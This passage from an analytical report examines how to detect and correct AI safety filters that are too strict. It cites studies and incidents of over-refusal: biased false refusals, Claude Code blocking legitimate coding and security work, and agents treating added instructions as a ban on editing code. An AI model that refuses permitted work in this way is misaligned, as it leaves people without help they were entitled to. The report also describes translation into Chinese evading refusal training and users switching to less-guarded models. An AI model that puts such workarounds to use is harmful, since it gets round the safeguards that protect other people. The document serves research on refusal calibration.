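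OpenAI has since tightened the restrictions for teenagers. On 18 August 2026, it began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT, in which it tries to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) lists tighter limits on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and dangerous activities for users aged 13 to 17.

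On 30 October OpenAI went further, with a plan to narrow the answers ChatGPT gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026). This amounts to a safety margin for one age group. The plan also included new safeguards against violence for users of all ages. OpenAI expected to begin introducing the changes within weeks.

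Strict rules don't guarantee safe answers. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that the promised safeguards weren't working properly (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI could respond by lowering the threshold for blocking, but that would also turn away more teenagers who are looking for help.

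OpenAI predicts each user's age to decide which rules apply to an account, so some adults get the stricter rules meant for teenagers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* mentions adults who complained that ChatGPT had identified them as teenagers. If 10% of accounts belonged to teenagers, and the age predictor recognised 90% of them but misclassified 3% of adults, about 23% of the accounts under the teen rules would belong to adults. One of these adults might ask about her eating disorder and get a reply designed for a child. A count of the content filter's mistakes could leave her out, because the filter correctly applied the rules set for her account.

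Ordinary health questions can be just as ambiguous. Someone who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous may be planning an overdose, or may have just given a child a second dose by mistake. A refusal might delay the first person's attempt and the second person's call to a doctor. To measure the harm, researchers would need clinicians to judge which refused questions required an answer, and would then have to find out what the people who asked them did next. Many users ask a chatbot about their health because they can do so anonymously, which makes the second step hard.

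### Unequal refusals

An average refusal rate can also hide differences between the groups that people ask about. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful messages to remove the abuse but keep the meaning, a job that a website's moderators might give a chatbot. The messages are offensive but the request is harmless, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake, along with any rewrite that added unnecessary moral advice. Across three English collections of messages, the models' refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%.

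Im and colleagues then compared the refused messages with all the messages in each collection. For each category of target *c*, such as religion, they calculated

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of refused messages that concern } c}{\text{share of all messages that concern } c}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the models refused messages in that category more often than average.

| Target of the message | Average ratio |
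|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Disability and other aspects of ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

Messages about race and ethnicity, sexual orientation, culture and socioeconomic class had ratios between 1.16 and 1.30. If a model refuses 10% of messages on average, a ratio of 1.63 means it refuses about 16% of those about nationality, and a ratio of 0.81 means it refuses about 8% of those about gender and sex. A moderator on a website for migrants would then be refused about twice as often as one dealing with sexist abuse.

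The categories describe the people the messages attack, who may not be the people using the model. Still, someone from a group that receives a lot of abuse is probably more likely to need a tool that cleans it up.

Some of the gap may reflect differences in how toxic the messages were. The models tended to refuse the more toxic ones, and the ratios are not adjusted for this. If the messages about nationality were more toxic than those about gender, a model could refuse more of them even if the target had no effect on its refusals. Im and colleagues also used another language model, Phi-4, to label the targets and the refusals, and people checked only a sample.

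Swear words seem to explain few of the wrongly refused messages, since only about 20% of such messages in one collection contained any. As in the cyber-defence contest, a list of forbidden words would have predicted poorly which messages the models refused.

Refusal rates also differed by language. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish messages, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The messages came from different sources, so language may not be the only reason. But when Im and colleagues translated one of the English collections into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite it, and translated the output back into English, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%.

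Moderators could avoid some refusals by translating into Chinese, but Im and colleagues suspect that the models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at detecting abuse in it. If so, translation exploits a gap in the safety training that someone with a harmful request could also use. It would be better to train the models to distinguish rewriting an insult from writing one.

This study, like the one on cyber defence, measured who gets refused but not what the refusals led to. A moderator may rewrite the message by hand. If there are thousands of messages and nobody has time to rewrite them, the abuse may stay online, or the website may delete the whole message, including the author's point.

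### Where refused users go

A refused user may move to a tool with weaker safeguards, which is called displacement. Hugging Face's investigators did this and published their reasons. Most other evidence about displacement is weaker.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports one developer's unverified claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, repeated the claim as evidence that American safeguards were too strict. Campbell writes that defenders "quietly work around the tools" but gives no data on how many do.

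Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions can "push workarounds into less transparent channels". The warning was about the US government's June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, which removed them altogether. Refusals affect only some requests, and many users will tolerate them for a better model.

Users can also be blocked without leaving the service. Protos' *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reports developers' complaints that Fable 5 would not check their cryptocurrency code, but the system was passing their requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This kind of fallback can keep people on a service with safeguards if the weaker model gives a useful answer.

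Displacement may become more common because security experts now recommend preparing for it. Rob Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to test a suitable open-weight model before they need one. An industry review of the Hugging Face breach, which Lee co-wrote, reached the same conclusion. A team that follows this advice may not send its next attack log to a commercial model at all, so no provider will record a refusal.

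A filter can therefore seem to improve without being changed, because people it wrongly blocked have left. In an invented example, security professionals send 1,000 benign requests a day and the filter blocks 200 of them, along with 10 harmful requests from other users. Its precision is 10 out of 210, or about 5%. If half the professionals leave, it blocks 100 benign requests and the same 10 harmful ones, so its precision rises to about 9%. Its overall block rate also falls if other users are blocked less often than the professionals.

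To measure displacement, a developer could compare wrongly blocked users with similar users who were not blocked, and see how many in each group were still active a month later. This comparison would not show where the users who left had gone. Someone who stopped using Claude might have switched to an unguarded model, another company's guarded model or a textbook, and the developer would need a survey or records from several companies to tell which.

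The harm also depends on what the user finds elsewhere. Hugging Face ended up with a capable model and kept its data private. Sherman (2026), writing before Hugging Face named the models, raises the concern in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that governments might remove this option. If the United States had banned Chinese models, the company would have had only the American ones that had just refused. A threshold that is tolerable while users have good alternatives could become too strict if those alternatives disappear.

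### Harms that refusals prevent

Defenders of strict filters can fairly object that the harms these filters prevent are also invisible. An attacker who gives up doesn't publish a report, and the people he would have attacked never find out. Hugging Face, by contrast, could describe its problem to the whole industry. Public complaints are therefore likely to make refusals look worse than they are.

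The earlier formula for the harms that *n* blocks avert, $n \cdot p \cdot a \cdot h$, has a counterpart for the harms they cause:

$$n \cdot (1-p) \cdot u \cdot k$$

*p* is again the precision, *u* is the share of wrongly blocked users who find no adequate help elsewhere, and *k* is the share of that group that comes to harm as a result.

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests, 1% of which are harmful. If 30% of the blocked attackers give up and 5% of their attempts would have succeeded, the filter prevents 1.5 harms. If 10% of the 9,900 wrongly blocked users find no help elsewhere and one in a thousand of those comes to harm, the filter causes about one harm. Assuming the harms are equally serious, it does more good than harm. If 20% find no help, it causes about two harms and does more harm than good. The block count is 10,000 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

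A product with weak safeguards can show what abuse stricter products prevent. Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, have prompted it to "digitally undress" people in photographs. Shrivastava cites an analysis of thousands of Grok's images. A large share showed people in minimal clothing such as bikinis, and the great majority of those people were women. Researchers also reported sexualised images of people who appeared to be minors. This is evidence that a missing safeguard lets through a great deal of abuse, but it can't show how strict the safeguard needs to be.

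The Hugging Face breach is also evidence for both sides, because one set of models refused too much and another may have refused too little. According to SANS, OpenAI had reduced refusals for hacking tasks in the models that broke in, because it wanted to test what they could do. Normal refusals might have stopped the break-in.

Nobody can count the attacks that refusals prevented, so a defender of strict filters could claim almost any number. Checking what attackers can do without the filtered model is one way to limit that claim. According to a Business Insider report cited by Forlini, GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. If GLM-5.2 can do a particular hacking task, Opus's refusal to do it prevents harm only from people who would not switch to GLM-5.2.

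Sysdig, a security company, said in July 2026 that it had documented a ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, so at least some attackers already have AI tools that will carry out attacks. But many people who harass someone with a fake image act on impulse and would not set up their own model. Refusals could therefore prevent a large share of that abuse while doing little to stop professional hackers, even if the filters for fake images and cyberattacks had identical catch rates.

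## Detecting an over-tight threshold from live data

A developer who suspects that a live filter is too strict can read the requests it blocked, but can't see what would have happened if they had gone through. The log looks the same whether a blocked request for malware would have led to an attack or its sender would have lost interest.

### Outcomes that a block hides

Courts have the same difficulty with bail. A judge can find out whether a defendant would come back for trial only by releasing him. Because judges choose whom to release, data on released defendants are weak evidence about the jailed ones. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty.

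D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. If an AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, he could check whether the borrower repaid. But he had no repayment record for a loan that the AI would have approved and the officer had refused, so past data can test a stricter rule but not a looser one.

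In the earlier invented example, thresholds A, B and C run from loosest to tightest. While A is live, of every million requests, the system answers 9,006 that B would block, 7 of them harmful, and the developer can look for signs of what happened after those answers. Once B is live, the system no longer answers such requests, so the best time to study a tighter threshold is before switching to it.

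D'Amour gives a formula for how much the missing outcomes matter when someone compares a live system with a proposed one. The range of possible answers has a width of

$$(1 + \ell) \cdot P(\text{live system blocks, proposed system answers})$$

where *ℓ* is the harm of a wrongful block divided by the harm of a miss. Suppose B is live, the developer is considering A, and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If all 9,006 requests were harmful, loosening the filter would add 9,006 misses. If all were benign, it would save as much harm as 9 misses cause. The count of blocks is compatible with both.

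A filter's developer can narrow this range more easily than a lender can, because the developer can learn a good deal about a blocked request from its text. The developer can also have the model write the withheld answer in a closed test environment and ask experts whether it would have helped an attacker. This test doesn't show what the user would have done with the answer.

A judge may notice something about a defendant that nobody writes down, and in that case *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for how an algorithm compares. A filter avoids this problem because it acts on a score that the developer can log. But the paper's exact estimates also require every kind of case to have some chance of being observed, and requests above a fixed cutoff have none.

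Retraining a filter only on the requests it let through doesn't solve the problem either, because the filter would never learn that some of the requests it blocks are harmless. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the equivalent approach to loan and bail decisions naive.

### Audit the margin, not the average

The simplest check is to draw a random sample of blocked requests and have experts label each one harmful or benign. Suppose B is live and the experts label 4 of 400 sampled requests harmful. The best estimate is that 1% of blocks are harmful, but the true share could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 2.5%.

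If 1% of blocked requests are harmful, the filter blocks 99 benign requests for each harmful one. Even if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block, that ratio alone doesn't justify choosing B over A, because A would have caught most of the same harmful requests.

| | Blocked at A and B | Blocked only at B | All blocks at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 7 | 97 |
| Benign | about 1,000 | about 8,999 | about 9,999 |
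| Share harmful | 8.3% | 0.08% | 0.96% |

Only 7 of the 9,006 marginal blocks are harmful, or less than 0.1%, so at that ratio B is too strict.

The audit of 400 blocks would almost certainly not reveal this. On average, A would also block 43 of the 400 requests, and those 43 would include 3.6 harmful ones. The other 357 would include 0.3. Almost all of the 4 harmful requests the experts found would therefore be among the 43, which have no bearing on the choice between A and B.

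A developer should therefore log every score and sample the marginal blocks separately. This takes far more reading, because a sample of 400 marginal blocks would contain no harmful request about 73% of the time. Reading all 9,006 would take about 750 hours at five minutes each, and the estimate would still be imprecise. Finding 7 harmful requests in one period is compatible with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 per period, so there could be as few as 620 or as many as 3,200 benign blocks for each extra catch.

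A large overshoot is easier to detect. If the developer tightens from B to C, only 1 of about 40,000 marginal blocks is harmful. A sample of 3,000 would probably contain no harmful blocks, which would be enough to show that they make up less than 0.1% of the total. An audit can therefore show that a threshold is far too strict, but not how to adjust one that is nearly right.

Experts' mistakes also matter more when harmful requests are this rare. If they wrongly label 1% of benign requests as harmful, they will report about 97 harmful requests among the 9,006 instead of 7, and B will look well justified. A second expert should check every request labelled harmful without knowing the first expert's label or whether the filter blocked it. The developer should also limit how many requests in a sample come from one person, since a blocked analyst who retries twenty times could fill much of it.

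If only 30% of the caught attempts would otherwise have led to harm, B's 7 extra catches avert 2.1 harms, with about 4,285 benign blocks for each harm averted. Even 30% may be too high. With the lower figures used earlier for attackers who give up and attempts that would have succeeded, there are about 429,000 benign blocks for each harm averted.

The developer needs to compare these figures with the harm of a completed attack. The ratio of 1,000 already accounts for misses that cause no harm, so applying it to the 4,285 would discount for them twice.

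Thousands of private conversations are too many for experts to read, so Anthropic has used a model to help review them. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups Claude conversations by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Across the groups, the average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with how often the company's safety classifiers flagged conversations.

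Groups of conversations with many flags but low ratings suggested false positives. They included advice on job applications, programming questions related to security or networking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The job applications may have triggered the classifiers because CVs contain a lot of personal information, as do attempts to track people. The comparison also revealed false negatives, as the classifiers flagged only 31% of a group of conversations about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

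Anthropic treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison would miss any mistake that the model and the classifiers shared. As *Clio* acknowledges, the method also can't find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It is good at revealing that a filter keeps blocking CVs, but it could easily overlook the 7 harmful requests among B's marginal blocks.

### Appeals

Appeals let users choose which blocks the developer reviews. One example comes from YouTube in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers from working. The company had to remove either too little or too much, and YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that it chose too much, knowing that some of the removed videos would break no rules. Removals more than doubled in the second quarter, to about 11 million according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos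 last quarter using more automation* (2020).

Appeals against YouTube's video removals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The number of videos restored on appeal rose from about 41,000 to 161,000, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The success rate of appeals therefore doubled, from about 25% to about 50%.

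YouTube received 159,000 more appeals and restored 120,000 more videos than in the previous quarter. If the older kinds of removal produced as many appeals as before, about 75% of the additional appeals succeeded, and the 50% average understates how often YouTube was wrong about the newly removed videos whose owners appealed.

But fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. The 161,000 restored videos were about 1.5% of all removals, so the error rate was at least that high if YouTube judged the appeals correctly. If every unappealed removal was also a mistake, the rate was above 98%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the actual rate can't be calculated from the appeals.

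The stricter policy also made mistaken removals harder to detect. YouTube usually didn't issue strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for videos it removed without human review, so creators had less reason to appeal. Reviewers normally clear millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter, which gives the company a direct count of false alarms. YouTube lost much of that information when it began making more mistakes.

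Published counts can contain errors. In June 2020 Google corrected its appeals total to exclude appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions. It also corrected some earlier figures for restored videos.

Appeals are probably even less useful for chatbots. A YouTube creator whose video was removed still wants it restored a week later, but a security analyst in the middle of an incident can't use an answer that arrives two days late. She will rephrase the question or use another tool, so the developer will receive no appeal.

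### Complaints

In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed more than 30 GitHub reports of blocks on seemingly harmless work. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026), which relays an article in The Register, connects the complaints to an updated classifier in Claude Opus 4.7. Users said that the classifier had blocked Russian-language prompts and cybersecurity teaching material, and that the system had ignored exemptions for approved security work.

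Those reports don't establish the total number of wrongful blocks. Thirty complaints could mean 300 wrongful blocks if one wrongly blocked user in ten complains, or 300,000 if one in 10,000 does. Complaints can also increase because a product has gained users or because people have learned from a news story where to complain.

Some of the April complaints may not have been caused by a threshold. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* (2026) attributes many refusals to three sentences that Anthropic's software added whenever Claude read a file. Some agents apparently took these as an order not to change the code. The claim comes from a personal blog and needs confirmation, but if it is right, loosening the classifier would not have helped those users.

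In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that every interaction was blocked. A classifier that gives different requests different scores would probably not block all of them, so a fault elsewhere seems more likely.

Anthropic also found three unrelated faults affecting Claude Code that spring and had fixed them all by 20 April. One came from a March decision to lower the tool's default reasoning effort. Users already annoyed by the quality of its work may have been more likely to report a block.

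The same uncertainty arose again that autumn with Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) describes complaints that Claude Code would not work on users' games. An Anthropic employee explained that the company had added two sentences to the tool's instructions to stop it from copying existing games. Other users reported blocks on reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works), but the cause of those blocks was unclear.

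One developer in that report had been running checks on his own software without trouble until 31 October. When Opus 5.5 stopped helping with them, he switched to Opus 4.8 and continued. His comparison is better evidence of a change than a count of complaints, because he gave two systems the same task. But it doesn't show whether the cause was the model, a classifier or the instructions.

Complaints are most useful for discovering a new kind of mistake quickly. The developer can match a complaint to the logged score and block code, repeat the request, and search the logs for similar requests from people who didn't complain.

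### Running a threshold silently

A developer can also run a second threshold silently alongside the live one and compare the two, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their shadow deployment. If A is live and B runs silently, the log will contain the 9,006 marginal requests, the answers users received and anything those users asked next. These later requests can help the developer distinguish someone fixing a bug in her own website from someone trying to hide his tracks.

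Silent running is also good at catching systematic faults before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic checker for signs of fabricated text in an AI agent's work. On its first silent run, a rule against repetition misfired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The developers fixed the rule the same day. If the checker had been live, the false alarm would have recurred daily.

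The checker then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. This is good evidence that the fix worked, but if the agent fabricated nothing in that time, it doesn't show whether the checker would catch a fabrication. After the fix, the developers also confirmed that the checker raised no false alarms on four harmless test cases. A checker with a 50% false alarm rate would still pass all four about 6% of the time.

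A filter that blocks nobody gives attackers no reason to disguise their requests and honest users no reason to leave. Its count of the requests it would have blocked can also be wrong, because once the filter is live, one user might give up after her first block and another might try the same request ten times.

Running the looser threshold A silently while B is live is less informative, because the developer learns which requests A would let through but not how their senders would have used the answers.

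### Comparing requests on either side of the cutoff

Requests that score just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, but the filter blocks only those above. Comparing what later happens to the users in each group therefore comes close to a randomised experiment. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied it to 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one.

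The scores didn't completely determine what happened. Facebook sometimes deleted a low-scoring comment because users had reported it, and other systems sometimes spared a high-scoring one. The researchers allowed for this by calculating

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome at the cutoff}}{\text{jump in the chance of deletion at the cutoff}}$$

Suppose that at an AI filter's cutoff, the chance of a block jumps from 5% to 85%, and the share of users still active a month later falls from 70% to 66%. Dividing the 4-point fall by the 0.8 increase in the chance of a block gives 5 points, so about one in twenty users blocked near the cutoff is no longer active a month later because of the block.

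On Facebook, users without recent violations whose comment scored just below the deletion threshold made about 13 comments in the next week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of them on average. Deleting a comment reduced the number the user made that week by about 4.6 and the number hidden or deleted by about 0.12, or roughly half. After four weeks, deletion no longer clearly affected how much people commented, but Facebook was still hiding and deleting less of what they wrote. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on either measure.

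These results suggest that blocking people can improve their behaviour without driving them away. But the study mostly measured rule-breaking by what Facebook's own systems caught, so someone who had learned to word threats more carefully would have appeared to have stopped making them.

The method suits safety filters because the requests just above the cutoff are the ones a slight loosening would release. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it works only at the threshold in use. If B is live, the method gives little information about requests near A, which have higher scores.

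It also assumes that people can't control which side of the threshold they land on. A determined user may reword a blocked request until it scores just below the threshold, so persistent users will be overrepresented there. Using only each person's first request near the threshold, as the Facebook study did with comments, should reduce this problem.

### Random assignment where the stakes are low

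If some misses are tolerable, a developer can randomly assign users to threshold A or the stricter threshold B. D'Amour explains that this works because both groups contain the same mix of attackers and honest users on average, even though the developer can't see the outcomes of blocked requests. If users under A get answers to 10 harmful requests per million and users under B get answers to 3, B's extra strictness stopped 7 per million. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the requests that both thresholds block.

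This works only if one user's threshold doesn't affect what happens to anyone else. An attacker could open several accounts until one lands in the looser group, then share the answers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite this kind of exploitation as one reason randomised tests of moderation are difficult. They also point out that leaving some users unmoderated exposes other people to harm. Assigning whole organisations or verified people instead of accounts would make cheating harder, but it wouldn't remove the risk to others.

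If 30% of answered harmful requests led to harm, and someone traced every case back to its source, a trial would need about seven million requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B. A large service could reach that number quickly for spam or phishing, though tracing the harm would be hard. For pathogens, it would be wrong to answer dangerous requests just to measure what followed.

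Harm to honest users is easier to measure if the developer compares only users who sent a request that scored between the two thresholds. The logged scores identify these users in both groups of a trial. Suppose 20% of users normally leave within a month, and blocking such a request raises this to 23%. The trial would need about 2,900 of these users in each group. If only 1% of users send such a request, comparing everyone would take about 28 million users per group, because the other 99% would dilute the effect.

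Starting with a loose threshold can even be justified by what is learned from the outcomes. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) found that when all cases look alike, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as results come in. Early approvals cause some losses, but they reveal outcomes that would stay unknown if the cases were refused.

This is the opposite of the earlier argument for launching a strict filter and loosening it later. The right order depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. A lender can absorb a few bad loans while it learns, and a developer can probably absorb some spam, but the harm from one pathogen release could outweigh the value of everything the developer learned.

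### A laboratory trial of what a miss is worth

Researchers can avoid the selective labels problem by giving volunteers the help a filter might block, but for a harmless task instead of a dangerous one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

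The volunteers had eight weeks to complete, without human guidance, tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that its result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times, so it did not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

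Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the volunteers with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. More of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 1.4 is right, roughly 30% of the AI group's successes at such a task depended on the models. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

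This result is much better evidence about $C_{fn}$, the harm done by a miss, than a count of blocked prompts. It suggests that answers from mid-2025 models gave novices only limited help in the laboratory. But the trial supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and it included no one who already had relevant skills. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them are improving. There seems to be no comparable published trial of 2026 models. A developer who used this result to loosen a filter on a 2026 model would have to assume that the newer model gives novices no more help than the older ones did.

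### Rare events

Live data can never show that the risk of a catastrophe is zero. Suppose a developer answers *n* requests and none of them leads to a catastrophe. If each had a probability *p* of doing so, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit for *p*:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the developer loosens the filter from B to A and answers the 9,006 marginal requests without a catastrophe, the true rate of catastrophe among such requests could still be as high as one in 3,000. If a catastrophe is as bad as 100 million wrongful blocks, the developer would have to show that the rate is below about one in 100 million to justify the change. This would take 300 million marginal requests without a catastrophe, or about 33 billion requests in total, and the model and its attackers would have changed long before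 the developer received that many.

The limit also holds only if the developer would hear about every catastrophe and connect it to the model. If the developer would learn of only half, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

Live data can therefore show that a safety margin blocks thousands of honest users, but not that it is unnecessary. A year without a catastrophe under B doesn't prove that the margin works, either. If catastrophes are as rare as one in 100 million marginal requests, the developer would almost certainly have had none under A too.

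## Ways to revise a threshold and check the revision

Once live data suggest that a filter is too strict, the developer can raise its cutoff the same afternoon. That gives up some safety in exchange for fewer wrongful blocks. Other changes take longer but can reduce wrongful blocks with a smaller loss of safety, and sometimes with none.

### Moving the cutoff or improving the classifier

In the invented example, suppose the developer switches from threshold B back to A. For every million requests, the filter then blocks about 9,000 fewer benign ones but misses 7 more harmful ones. Suppose the developer instead retrains the classifier, and the new version, D, catches 97% of harmful requests, as B does, but blocks only 0.2% of benign ones. D then blocks about 8,000 fewer benign requests per million than B.

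| Filter | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests blocked | Total harm, if a miss equals 1,000 wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | about 1,000 | 11,000 |
| B | 3 | about 10,000 | 13,000 |
| D | 3 | about 2,000 | 5,000 |

Retraining can also change how strict the filter should be. With the old classifier, going from A to B blocked 1,286 more benign requests for each extra catch, which was too many. Going from A to D, which uses the retrained classifier, blocks only about 143 more per extra catch. A developer who has loosened a filter may therefore be right to tighten it again once the classifier improves.

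Retraining takes time, though, and for every million requests, filtering at B instead of A does extra harm equal to 2,000 wrongful blocks. With harms weighted this way, the developer should loosen the threshold now and retrain afterwards.

Adding a different kind of detector can also improve the trade-off. Anthropic found that its internal probes and external classifiers each caught things the other missed. If two scores have unrelated errors of the same typical size, averaging them reduces the error by about 29%. Real detectors share some of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

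Sometimes the classifier works as trained, but the written rules are too broad. The developer then has to rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier on them, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology filter.

### What happens when a filter triggers

A wrongful block does less harm if the user still gets a useful answer. Suppose a fallback model gives a good answer to nine in ten of the honest users whose requests B blocks. The 1,286 benign blocks that B makes for each extra catch then do about as much harm as 129 outright blocks. If a miss is as harmful as 1,000 outright blocks, B is now better than A, without any change to the threshold. This assumes the fallback model is too weak to help attackers, who also get its answers.

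A developer needs to measure how often the fallback answer is good enough. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Vaughan (2026) warns that the fallback model, GPT-5.2, is stricter about security topics. A defender whose request goes to GPT-5.2 may therefore still get a refusal.

The user also needs to know that a fallback has happened. Otherwise she may trust a weaker model's code review as if it came from the stronger one, or decide that the product has got worse and leave without reporting anything. A Codex update of 29 October 2026 added clearer explanations of safety blocks and a choice of safer follow-up prompts, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Attackers can learn from a notice that they have set off the filter, but they can probably learn much the same from a sudden drop in quality.

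When a classifier triggers, it can also change the model's instructions instead of stopping the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "response steering", in which a classifier that flags a possible request for spam or malware adds instructions to the system prompt. An honest user who is wrongly flagged might then still get most of an answer, but the developer will find these false positives harder to count because the replies look ordinary in the log.

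Too many interruptions can lead users to switch protection off. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the user's computer, and used to ask for approval before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users gave the agent full access or wrote very broad exceptions. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". The strict rule may have left these users less protected than a milder one would have.

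OpenAI had a second AI agent review these actions in place of the user. The reviewer approves about 99% of them. When it rejects one, it gives the coding agent a reason, and in more than half of cases the coding agent finds an acceptable alternative without asking anyone. In OpenAI's illustration, 10,000 actions would have produced 720 approval requests before the change and 3 after it.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

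Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it shouldn't. This works badly when the danger lies in the amount of detail. In an example from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technically worded question about igniting a material used in fireworks, including figures and a parts list, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same information.

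Yuan and colleagues work at OpenAI and developed an alternative for GPT-5 called *safe completion*. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During the later stage of training, one reward model scores how well the response follows the safety policy (*s*) and another scores how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

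$$r = h \cdot s$$

A full set of instructions for a weapon gets a reward of 0 because *s* is 0. A bare refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with *h* = 0.6 gets 0.6, so training favors it over the refusal.

The formula also lets the model trade a little safety for a lot of helpfulness. An answer that breaks the policy slightly (*s* = 0.7) but is completely helpful (*h* = 1) scores 0.7, which is higher than the safe overview's score. This could be one reason Yuan and colleagues saw slightly more policy violations on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing in their controlled experiment. They think the additional violations were probably less severe.

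In that experiment, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the method of safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Human reviewers judged the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written each answer or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
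|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence about the method, and it shows a clear gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. Reviewers also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe.

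The remaining failures were also milder, which a count of unsafe answers would not have shown. On biology prompts, an AI grader judged that 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could do moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

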